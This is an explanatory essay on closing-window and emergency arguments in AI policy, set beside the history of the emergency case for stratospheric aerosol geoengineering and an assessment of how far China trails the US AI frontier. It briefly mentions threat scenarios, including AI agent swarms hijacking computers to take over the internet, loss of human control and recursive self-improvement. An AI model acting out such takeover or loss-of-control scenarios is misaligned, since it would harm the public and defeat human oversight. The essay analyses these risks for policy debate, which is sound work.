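# Urgency and crisis framing in arguments about frontier AI development

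## What is a closing-window argument?

A closing-window argument says that people must act before the usual deliberation is complete because a chance to prevent a harm or secure a benefit will soon be gone. Such arguments are common in public disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), and by late 2026 heads of government were making them. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must "urgently" unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He justified the urgency by saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to reach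 a deal in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The case has four components. The first is a threat, AI that advances faster than people can control it, though other versions start from a prize. The second is a deadline, the arrival of self-improving AI, and the third is a remedy, the G20 deal. The fourth is deliberation that the speaker would shorten or skip. For Burnham, this is negotiation among governments with very different interests, which would have to finish by the end of the following year. Speakers tend to leave the fourth component unstated, perhaps because few people want to be seen arguing against careful thought.

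Each component can fail while the others hold. Burnham can point to Britain's AI Security Institute, which The Straits Times reported finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This finding supports the claim about the threat but not the one about the date, and someone who accepts both claims may still doubt that the G20 can agree on anything useful.

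The deadline is the part of the argument that varies most between speakers. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, gives a fairly exact one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. In other arguments, the window closes when a lead over a competitor runs out. Some deadlines have no date, only a phrase such as "while we still can". Undated deadlines are much harder to prove wrong than dated ones.

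The Collingridge dilemma is one general explanation for why a window would close. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes it as the problem that a technology's effects are often hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily. Regulators know too little at first to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology has spread and the rules cost more or achieve less. A closing-window argument about AI regulation is in effect a claim about how far AI has moved from the early phase to the later one. By Amodei's account, AI was in the early phase in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic concluded that laws should mainly make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results, and it has now left that phase.

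### Frontier AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The frontier moves quickly. Amodei writes that in four years, models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A law that names today's frontier models may therefore cover middling ones by the time it takes effect.

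Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It does not yet exist. In its November 30, 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, treats superintelligence as something to "look ahead to" and proposes limits on how capable it may become relative to people.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its more capable successors. A model writes code and runs experiments for the next model, which is better at that work and so helps produce the one after it sooner. If this effect is strong enough, progress speeds up without anyone hiring more researchers. Amodei believes this process has begun and is the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing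 Too Fast*, uses the term in a stronger sense, in which models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. The process is under way in the weaker sense but not yet in the stronger one, so people who agree on every fact about the laboratories can still disagree about whether the deadline has passed.

### Five versions of the argument

Five closing-window arguments recur in debates about frontier AI.

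1. A rival will win: the United States is only slightly ahead of China, and rules or pauses would give the lead away. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put that lead at six to nine months in June 2026, as reported by Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

2. Superintelligence is imminent: machines far abler than people may arrive before slow institutions have made up their minds, so the institutions must hurry. Amodei thinks that if current trends hold for "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

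3. Careful developers must be first: somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so people who take its dangers seriously should get there before people who do not. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, comes close to this in writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind.

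4. Delay costs lives: if AI will cure diseases, then each year of delay costs the lives of patients whom those cures would have saved. Amodei feels this urgency personally, having lost a father to a disease for which a cure came just a few years later.

5. Development must stop now: nobody may be able to control superintelligence once it exists, so governments have to forbid it beforehand. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for "another warning shot", and on the same day US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, as reported by Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

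One person can hold several of these arguments at once. Amodei appears under three of them and concludes from them together that the industry should slow down, though none of the three obviously supports that conclusion. This approach is called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development.

All five arguments have the same four components, but they call for opposing remedies. Amodei published the first call for pacing on September 12, 2026. Two days later Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, summed up the split in the capital as "Let 'er rip vs. hit the brakes", with President Trump firmly in the first camp. Leavy (2026) replied on September 16 in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that a country can win the AI race either by producing the model that everyone else downloads and builds on or by reaching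 superintelligence first, and that pacing would endanger both. Miotti's article and the bill to ban superintelligence followed on September 23.

Leavy and Miotti both treat superintelligence as a real prospect and think that the wrong choice now would do great harm. Leavy warns of losing American leadership and would cut the inspections and tests that Amodei wants before a model's release. Miotti warns of losing human control and would act without waiting for more evidence. Knowing that time is short isn't enough to choose between them. A reader also has to judge which danger is worse and whether the proposed remedy would avert it.

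Some statements contain urgent calls for both progress and restraint. OpenAI calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and in the same text asks for limits on superintelligence. It derives both positions from the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control of the future. The positions are consistent, but the two kinds of urgency will compete whenever a safety test threatens to delay a model.

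Opponents often dispute the proposed remedy rather than the deadline. Sacks, who had warned in June that the American lead was short, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Sacks objected that the fixed costs of compliance would crush the many small custom models that businesses use. That objection does not depend on how soon superintelligence arrives.

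### What people would shorten or skip

The deliberation at issue includes legislation, public consultation, safety testing, peer review and treaty negotiation. These differ in how long they take and whom they protect.

Closing-window arguments usually criticize legislation for being too slow. Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello, and says AI can be transformed in the several years Congress may take to act. He concedes in the same passage that the slowness is often for the best, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. A short deadline also changes what people count as slow. VandeHei and Allen treat it as a sign of failure that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". Eleven weeks is very little time to draft, debate and pass a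 national law on a technical subject, and it seems long only to someone who already accepts the deadline.

Public consultation gives a say to people outside companies and ministries. An argument for legislating quickly can undermine its own aim if it cuts that consultation short, because Amodei counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing frontier development. Calls to slow AI down usually ask legislators to pass a statute faster so that everyone has more time to deal with the technology. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a rushed statute would be.

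Amodei wants more safety testing of AI models before release and faster testing of the things AI may help invent. In his policy essay, he proposes mandatory outside tests of the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three). He also asks drug regulators, whose approval process typically takes seven to eight years, to accept AI simulation in place of some slow experiments. VandeHei and Allen report that the November plan would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

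Peer review, in which other specialists check research before a journal publishes it, is slow enough to be a problem in this field. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the danger that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They searched the databases in September 2024 and submitted their article in August 2025. When it was published in January 2026, the newest paper in their sample was more than a year old. Much of the debate has moved to blogs, books and company essays, which are not peer-reviewed.

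Burnham would shorten one step, treaty negotiation, which includes working out how each country could verify that the others were keeping their word. Amodei names verification among the difficulties of any agreement with authoritarian governments.

### Urgency, crisis and emergency

People use "urgency", "crisis" and "emergency" almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion. Urgency means only that little time remains. Buying a train ticket before the fare goes up is urgent, but nobody is in danger. A crisis adds a threat. A family that will lose its home on Friday is in a crisis, but the usual laws still apply. An emergency is a status that permits exceptional measures. In an emergency, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without consent, and a government may use powers that the constitution otherwise withholds.

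Burnham described a crisis and asked for ordinary diplomacy at higher speed. The word "emergency" was already in use. Common Dreams ran the headline *'This Is an Emergency'* on September 9, 2026, over a story about Congress's failure to act on warnings from AI insiders, but even there the demand was for urgent regulation, which is a normal task for a legislature. Emergency framing in the full sense presents a problem as an emergency that justifies measures that would otherwise be out of bounds. It needs the further premise that ordinary measures would come too late and exceptional ones would work, which doesn't follow from a crisis alone. Researchers have argued over the conditions for a genuine emergency in the case of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away.

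Securitization theory describes how an issue acquires this status. Scholars of international relations in Copenhagen, including Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, developed it in the 1990s. They argued that calling something an existential threat is a political act, which takes the issue out of ordinary politics, where people bargain and vote, and makes extraordinary measures seem legitimate. The act succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) applied the theory to American AI companies, which Werner describes as having moved from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning that China might develop advanced AI first. Werner's main example is a newspaper article in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "us" against China, making the company and the country hard to tell apart. The audience was the US national security establishment,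 and the measures Altman sought were large public investments in infrastructure.

A sceptic can take the theory too far, because it explains how a claim of danger gains political force but not whether the claim is true. Some threats are real and fast whatever anyone calls them. Declaring an emergency doesn't change when a flood reaches a town. Werner criticises the companies' rhetoric but also believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage in it.

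Bareis and colleagues are more suspicious. They observe that doomsday scenarios imply "a closing window of action", which helps attract media attention, and they found many bold, poorly supported claims in the papers they read. Their review is good evidence that much of the older academic literature was poorly argued, but weak evidence about the dangers of late 2026, because their search predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In Amodei's view, that model's hacking ability proved that AI has become a tool of "global and national strategic consequence".

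## How did the climate-emergency case for geoengineering fare?

For twenty years, climate researchers have argued over whether an emergency could justify stratospheric aerosol injection, the best-known form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft, balloons or guns would put fine reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The idea entered serious debate largely as an emergency measure, but within a decade many researchers in the field had turned against that description, including some who wanted the research to continue.

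### Why speed mattered

Large volcanic eruptions show how the method would work. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere, where it turned into particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. These particles scattered sunlight back to space, and the Earth's surface was about 0.5 °C cooler on average over the following year.

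Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, suggested doing the same thing on purpose. The particles stay up for one or two years, against about a week for similar particles lower down, so a fairly small supply goes a long way. Crutzen (2006), in *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections*, priced one to two million tonnes of sulphur a year at $25–50 billion and expected the cooling to begin within about half a year. (Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects.)

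He started from a problem with air pollution. Particles near the ground were causing more than 500,000 early deaths a year, but they also cooled the planet, so cleaning the air would uncover warming that the dirt had hidden. A few per cent of the same sulphur, placed much higher, could do the same cooling. The emergency comes later in the essay. If the world warmed by more than 2 °C, or by more than 0.2 °C a decade, Crutzen thought aerosols could serve as an "escape route", and the only one quick enough. He wanted emission cuts first and warned governments not to use the idea as an excuse for weak climate policy. But he had little faith in them. Sufficient cuts looked to him like "a pious wish", and he had come to the idea out of "desperation", according to Stafford (2006), in *Should we flood the air with sulfur?*

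Novim, an American non-profit organisation, brought ten researchers together for a week in August 2008 to work out what scientists would need to learn about climate engineering as an emergency measure. The resulting report, *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues, 2009), defined a climate emergency as severe consequences that arrive too fast for even immediate emission cuts to avert much of them. The group considered only remedies that could help within several years, which left reflecting sunlight. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that emission cuts would need several decades to stabilise its concentration and begin to lower it, and schemes for removing it from the air are no quicker. The definition thus ruled out emission cuts, the main alternative, before the group considered how likely such an emergency was. The group said only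 that it was a "non-negligible possibility".

They called large-scale geoengineering in the near term "extraordinarily risky", warned that it might not work against some kinds of emergency, and took no position on whether anyone should develop it or even do the research they had outlined.

### Arming the future

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner wrote the reasoning out in full and called it the "arm the future" argument. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, gives it nine steps, which in short form run:

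1. Cutting emissions is by far the best response to climate change.
2. Governments have made little progress on it.
3. They will probably not do much better soon.
4. Without great progress, people may one day, perhaps fifty years from now, have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
5. Both are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So people who have to choose should choose geoengineering.
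8. They will not have that choice unless serious research begins soon.
9. So serious research must begin now.

The deadline in step 8 is close even though the catastrophe in step 4 is decades away, so someone can urge haste without claiming that an emergency already exists.

Gardiner's best objection concerns that gap. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out at once, but someone who expects that children may fall in has time to build a wall. People in 2010 still had time to prepare. They could have put enormous sums into cheap clean energy, stockpiled solar panels or set up a programme for climate refugees, and the nine steps include none of these. Gardiner also points out that the generation asking for the research would itself have caused the emergency. He doubts that the research would be harmless, because the prospect of a technical fix could weaken the will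 to cut emissions and so make the catastrophe more likely.

The objections are weaker than Gardiner suggests. A government can both fund aerosol research and stockpile solar panels. It is also unclear whether research would weaken emission cuts. Blackstock and colleagues thought the effect too complex to predict, since research that found severe side effects would leave the case for cuts largely unchanged. But Gardiner does show that aerosol research has to compete with other ways of helping future people, and that the size of the catastrophe is not enough to rank them.

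### Did any climate danger qualify?

Joshua Horton of Harvard asked what an emergency is and whether the climate offers one. In Horton (2015), in *The Emergency Framing of Solar Geoengineering*, an emergency has three attributes:

- high risk, meaning a reasonable chance of a substantial loss
- urgency, meaning that circumstances call for a rapid response
- necessity, meaning that people regard the response in question as essential to avoiding the loss

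The best candidates for a climate emergency were tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. Scientists considered about ten plausible, including the collapse of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheets, the dieback of tropical forests, disrupted monsoons, and the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward. Drawing on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, Horton found none that was likely, abrupt and highly damaging at once. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice came closest, but experts thought the damage from it would be manageable. The collapse of an ice sheet would do vast damage, but over centuries or longer.

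That was a judgement on the evidence of about 2013, and Horton allowed that an unknown tipping point might still turn up. Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015), in *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, argued that even if one did, aerosols might not stop the system from tipping or bring it back. Ice sheets, forests and ocean currents change slowly, and they may give no reliable warning when the climate warms quickly. Governments would then act only after the tipping had begun. By that time the old state may no longer be stable, and restoring it would probably require over-cooling the planet, which might not work.

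Monsoons can shift fast enough to look like an emergency, but these shifts are regional. Aerosols act on the whole globe and change rainfall unevenly, so they could easily make a regional crisis worse. To decide how much to spray, governments would also have to rely on the same climate models that had just failed to predict the tipping point. Models that miss a tipping point probably underestimate how strongly the climate responds, so doses based on them would tend to be too high.

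The emergency case for geoengineering has a timing problem that arises even before anyone decides how much to use. Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014), in *‘In case of emergency press here’*, took their standard from international law, under which a state that pleads necessity has to show "grave and imminent peril". Scientists have only a limited ability to predict abrupt climate change, and by the time they agree and politicians accept their conclusion, the peril may already have arrived. This makes it tempting to act pre-emptively, on much weaker evidence than the standard requires.

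### The reply from speed

Defenders of the emergency case reply, with good reason, that no other known tool could act as fast as geoengineering. Horton concedes this while rejecting the emergency framing. If warming suddenly accelerated and harvests began to fail on several continents, emission cuts that began that day would take decades to help, and people could adapt only so far. Risky geoengineering might well be better than none, and governments that had refused to study it would have only an untested version to use.

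The physical claim behind the reply has held up. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, reports that climate models and historical precedents support it, and that aerosols could start to lower the average global temperature within months. Their effect on rainfall in a given region is much less clear, and for some regions the models disagree on whether rainfall would increase or decrease.

People would also want to restore more than the average surface temperature. In *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024) simulated two ways of using aerosols in a world with very high emissions. In one, gradual spraying from 2020 held warming at 1.5 °C. In the other, spraying began only in 2080, when a large dose rapidly brought warming back down to 1.5 °C.

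The late dose cooled the surface slightly more than intended, but much of the heat stayed in the deep ocean, where it continues to contribute to sea-level rise. In the North Atlantic, surface water normally becomes dense enough to sink each winter. That sinking had stopped by about 2060 and, except for one year in one region, did not resume before the simulation ended in 2100. Fresh water had made the surface water too light to sink, even with the cooling. Gradual spraying from 2020 worked much better, though the sinking still mostly failed in one of the two regions studied.

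Pflüger and colleagues used one model and deliberately chose an extreme scenario, so they have not shown that every late intervention would fail. But their result makes it hard to keep thinking of aerosols as something that can be held in reserve until an emergency begins. Supporters of geoengineering could also use the result to argue for starting early, which would replace the old closing-window argument with a new one.

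### Who declares the emergency?

Horton's other main objection is political. He argues that physical events alone do not make an emergency, because people must agree on what counts as one and someone must have the authority to declare it. Giving that authority to a panel of scientists takes a decision about the whole planet out of elected representatives' control, while giving it to governments concentrates power. The Roman Republic gave dictators near-absolute power for limited periods, until the dictatorship overwhelmed the republic's other institutions. India's government used the Emergency of 1975–77 to set aside civil and political rights on a large scale.

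Sillmann, Horton and colleagues write that an emergency can only be "declared", not "discovered". Their example is the West Antarctic ice sheet. By 2015 there was already evidence that the ocean had pushed it past a tipping point, but nobody had declared an emergency.

In *Considering stratospheric aerosol injections beyond an environmental frame*, Young (2023) argues that once the technology exists, governments used to pre-emptive security thinking may deploy it whether or not the climate has crossed any scientific threshold. Powerful states may also race to control it.

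Emergency rule in general carries these dangers. A crash programme of emission cuts would carry them too if governments suspended normal politics to push it through. Horton accepts that institutions can restrain emergency powers. He has given a strong reason for safeguards, which is a separate matter from whether aerosols would work.

### The same scientist, a different remedy

Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter, who had signed the 2015 paper against emergency geoengineering, declared a planetary emergency four years later. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, put the idea into a formula:

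E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

Here E is the emergency, R the risk and U the urgency. Risk is the probability of a bad outcome (p) multiplied by the damage it would do (D). Urgency is the time a response takes (the reaction time, τ) divided by the time left in which a response can still work (the intervention time, T). A situation is an emergency if risk and urgency are both high. If τ is longer than T, people have "lost control".

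Lenton and colleagues estimated that the reaction time, which is how long the world would need to reach net zero emissions, was at least 30 years. Net zero is the point at which people add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove. They thought the intervention time left to prevent climate tipping might already have shrunk towards zero.

They estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide and keep an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. Annual emissions were over 40 billion tonnes, so this carbon budget would last about twelve years. Thawing permafrost and dying forests might use up 300 billion tonnes of it, which would cut the time to about five years. If the time available ends when the budget runs out, τ / T is about 2.4, or 6 with the permafrost and forests included, so the response takes longer than the time available in both cases.

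As T, the time left to act, approaches zero, E, the measure of emergency, grows without limit, even though a response can by then no longer prevent the outcome. A very high E is therefore a poor guide to how much good a response would do. Lenton and colleagues address this by pointing out that people can still influence how fast the damage from tipping builds up. Emission cuts are therefore still worth making after the threshold has passed. For example, past emissions may already have committed the world to about ten metres of sea-level rise, but that could take 10,000 years at 1.5 °C of warming and less than 1,000 years above 2 °C.

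The formula also requires estimates of p and D, which nobody can make with much confidence for a worldwide cascade of tipping points. It makes the reasoning explicit, but declaring an emergency is still a judgment.

Lenton's two papers are consistent because they concern different remedies. A scientist can believe that the planet is in an emergency and also that the emergency is no argument for aerosols. Emission cuts act on the cause of the warming, so they lower the risk of reaching whichever tipping point is nearest, and nobody has to predict when it will come. They reduce ordinary warming even if every forecast of tipping is wrong. An emergency dose of aerosols has to suit the particular system that is failing, arrive in time and be about the right size, and it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air.

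Under the formula, the reply that geoengineering works quickly weakens the case for urgency, because a remedy that works in half a year has a short reaction time. People can wait before using it, provided they have it ready and will see the danger coming. Step 8 of the "arm the future" argument concerns the first condition, and Sillmann and Markusson both doubt that the second would be met.

### Where the argument stands in 2025 and 2026

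Evidence since Horton's paper points to greater risk. Lenton led the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, a synthesis by more than 160 researchers, for the University of Exeter (2025). According to Global Government Forum's *First climate ‘tipping point’ has been crossed, finds major report*, the report found that the world has crossed its first climate tipping point, for warm-water coral reefs, and that current pledges will probably lead to more than 2 °C of warming before 2100. Horton's finding that no tipping point was at once likely, abrupt and highly damaging now looks dated, at least for reefs.

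The doubts about the remedy have held up better. Reefs are dying from acidification and pollution as well as heat, and reflecting sunlight does not reduce acidification. Monsoon disruption puts more people at risk than any other tipping point, according to Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* (2025), and spraying aerosols globally might make it worse. In *The interaction of solar radiation modification with Earth system tipping elements*, Futerman, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) note that people had long cited avoiding tipping points as a major benefit of reflecting sunlight, though nobody had assessed the physics comprehensively.

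The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) shows how hard it is to set a numerical deadline. The current estimate is that it would begin to collapse at 4 °C of warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C. But van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) argue in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* that a single temperature may be the wrong measure. In their model, the circulation survived 5.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly but collapsed at about 2 °C when carbon dioxide rose faster. Collapse may therefore begin at much less warming than the central estimate.

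Supporters of solar geoengineering have largely moved to a different argument, which Horton recommended in 2015 and which they call peak shaving. Governments would use a limited amount of aerosol for a limited time to reduce peak warming while emissions fall, and nobody would need to declare an emergency. Events have made this argument more attractive. *Precaution means non-use* (University of Amsterdam, 2026) reports that the UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without its main decision, and that the draft under discussion acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5 °C within a few years. In May, the UN Environment Programme had found that sunlight reflection is not currently a viable response but that continued research under global oversight would be prudent.

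Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the university, and her co-authors want no development, outdoor experiments or deployment. They argue that only full-scale use could reveal the risks, and by then people would be living with them. Much of the dispute is about whether that is true, which is partly a technical question. Horton thinks small and medium-sized trials could answer many of the key questions. If he is wrong, a research programme can't deliver what its supporters promise.

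Some opponents do not believe that there is a climate emergency. In Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, a former supporter of the research writes that keeping a technology for emergencies assumes a clear threshold, and that none exists. He thinks governments are more likely to deploy aerosols in a "fake emergency" than in a real one. His greatest fear is termination shock. If aerosol spraying stopped suddenly while greenhouse gases were still high, most of the warming it had masked would return within one to five years. Crutzen had counted the ability to stop at short notice as a safety feature, but it is one only if the aerosols are masking little warming.

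The emergency language persists. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a collection of tributes to Crutzen's essay, the climate modeller Govindasamy Bala thanks him for urging research into "emergency response options". Crutzen was right to be gloomy about emissions, which reached a record in 2025, more than 25 per cent above their level when he wrote. Governments have settled little. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on sunlight reflection and adopted neither.

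### What carries over to AI

Evidence of an emergency doesn't by itself support a particular remedy, for AI or for the climate. Markusson's problem with forewarning also applies to AI, and is probably worse there. If scientists and politicians struggle to agree in time about changes that take decades, they'll struggle more with changes that take months, and they'll be more tempted to act before there is enough evidence. Who may declare an emergency is as unsettled for AI as for the climate, and some of the people warning about AI also sell it.

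Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after emissions stop, whereas a halt to training new AI models would take effect at once if everybody obeyed it. The delay in AI comes from politics, the difficulty of checking compliance, and models that people have already copied and developers cannot recall. Climate scientists could also test claims of emergency against ice ages, eruptions and climate models they had spent decades improving, but AI researchers have no comparable record for superintelligence. Horton's failure to find a qualifying climate danger in 2015 is therefore no evidence that AI lacks one.

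The remedies also differ. Aerosols would leave the cause of the warming alone, while a careful developer who hurries to be first adds to the progress that is supposed to be dangerous. The case against emergency geoengineering applies more strongly to that plan than to calls to slow down, which are closer to emission cuts. But emission cuts do some good even if every tipping point turns out to be far away, whereas a long pause in AI might not if the danger proved remote. People would then have given up medicines and other benefits for little in return, so the case for a pause depends more on being right about the danger than the case for emission cuts does.

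## Is a rival about to take a decisive lead in AI?

A pause is riskier if a rival ignores it. The race claim is that China is only slightly behind the United States and wants the same kind of AI, and that the first country to build it will dominate the others for a long time. If all of that is true, a democracy that deliberates for a few months could lose its independence.

Official American policy treats AI as a race. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan begins with the words "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government, especially in the Pentagon.

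Amodei makes a more careful case for not letting authoritarian states build AI first. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Amodei fears that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if those projects avoided an accident, Amodei argues, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This argument is harder to dismiss than the slogans because it doesn't treat every delay as fatal.

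Critics of Amodei's plan think even that much slowing would help China. Leavy agrees with President Trump that whoever wins AI, wins, and adds that Chinese companies already lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of such models, three billion times in six months. Leavy expects developing countries that build on Chinese models to become dependent on China.

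Accepting that there is a race doesn't settle whether to sell China chips, because the people who describe one don't all define it the same way. Amodei wants democracies to reach powerful AI first and would deny China advanced chips. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack" and would rather have Chinese AI running on American chips than give China a reason to make its own.

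### Who has gained from the race

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. One official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead, an early example of using the race to argue against regulation.

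Defence companies benefited from fears of a Chinese lead in AI. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and over roughly the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and started a hedge fund shortly afterwards. The fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

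The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT appeared a month later, and three ideas spread among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals. Under Trump, officials continued to treat AI as a race but disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction".

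Someone who profits from a claim can still be right about it. Palantir would probably have sold software to the Pentagon without a Chinese threat, and a company that makes drone defences may be correct that enemy drones are coming. The other side has financial ties too. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls "misguided". Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy. With so many interested parties, it is better to check the claim directly, particularly since Americans have wrongly believed a rival was ahead before, as with Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

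### Is China close?

The latest measurement, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), puts China's best open-weight model about three months behind the American frontier. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis scores old and new models on a common scale, the Progress Index. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the day a closed model first matched its score on this index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368.

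This kind of number is easy to misread because it grows by a day every day until the follower publishes something better. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on November 4, and it had grown to 93 by December 3 although neither model had changed. Lags on the day of release are easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that frightened American investors in January 2025, was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95. Three models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sign of a growing American lead.

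Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate, based on how long a task models can complete, is 4.4 months. Both figures cover open models from all countries, though the leading open model is Chinese. The gap is widest in hacking and computer security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of those skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier.

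Chinese readers may read a different account of the same model. The commentator Zhou Li, 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that GLM-5.3 ranked first in the world on one cybersecurity test, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. A model can top one test and trail on a broader set, so the two accounts are compatible. Comparisons over several years are even harder. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to judge all past models by a single set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

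Most of the experts consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) put China about half a year behind, and in June Sacks estimated six to nine months. VandeHei concedes that nobody has a "rock-solid way to measure it". The largest unknown is what companies have not released. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true gap is longer than 93 days, but the difference would not appear in public data.

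Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring the lead. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks about three times as long. Recursive self-improvement could therefore increase the American lead in ability even if the lag in months did not change.

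On the evidence available, China is close to the frontier and ahead in open-weight models, a category Leavy cares about. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind China's Kimi. But no Chinese model leads on any of the broad measures, so an overall Chinese lead is still a forecast.

### Is China racing for the same thing?

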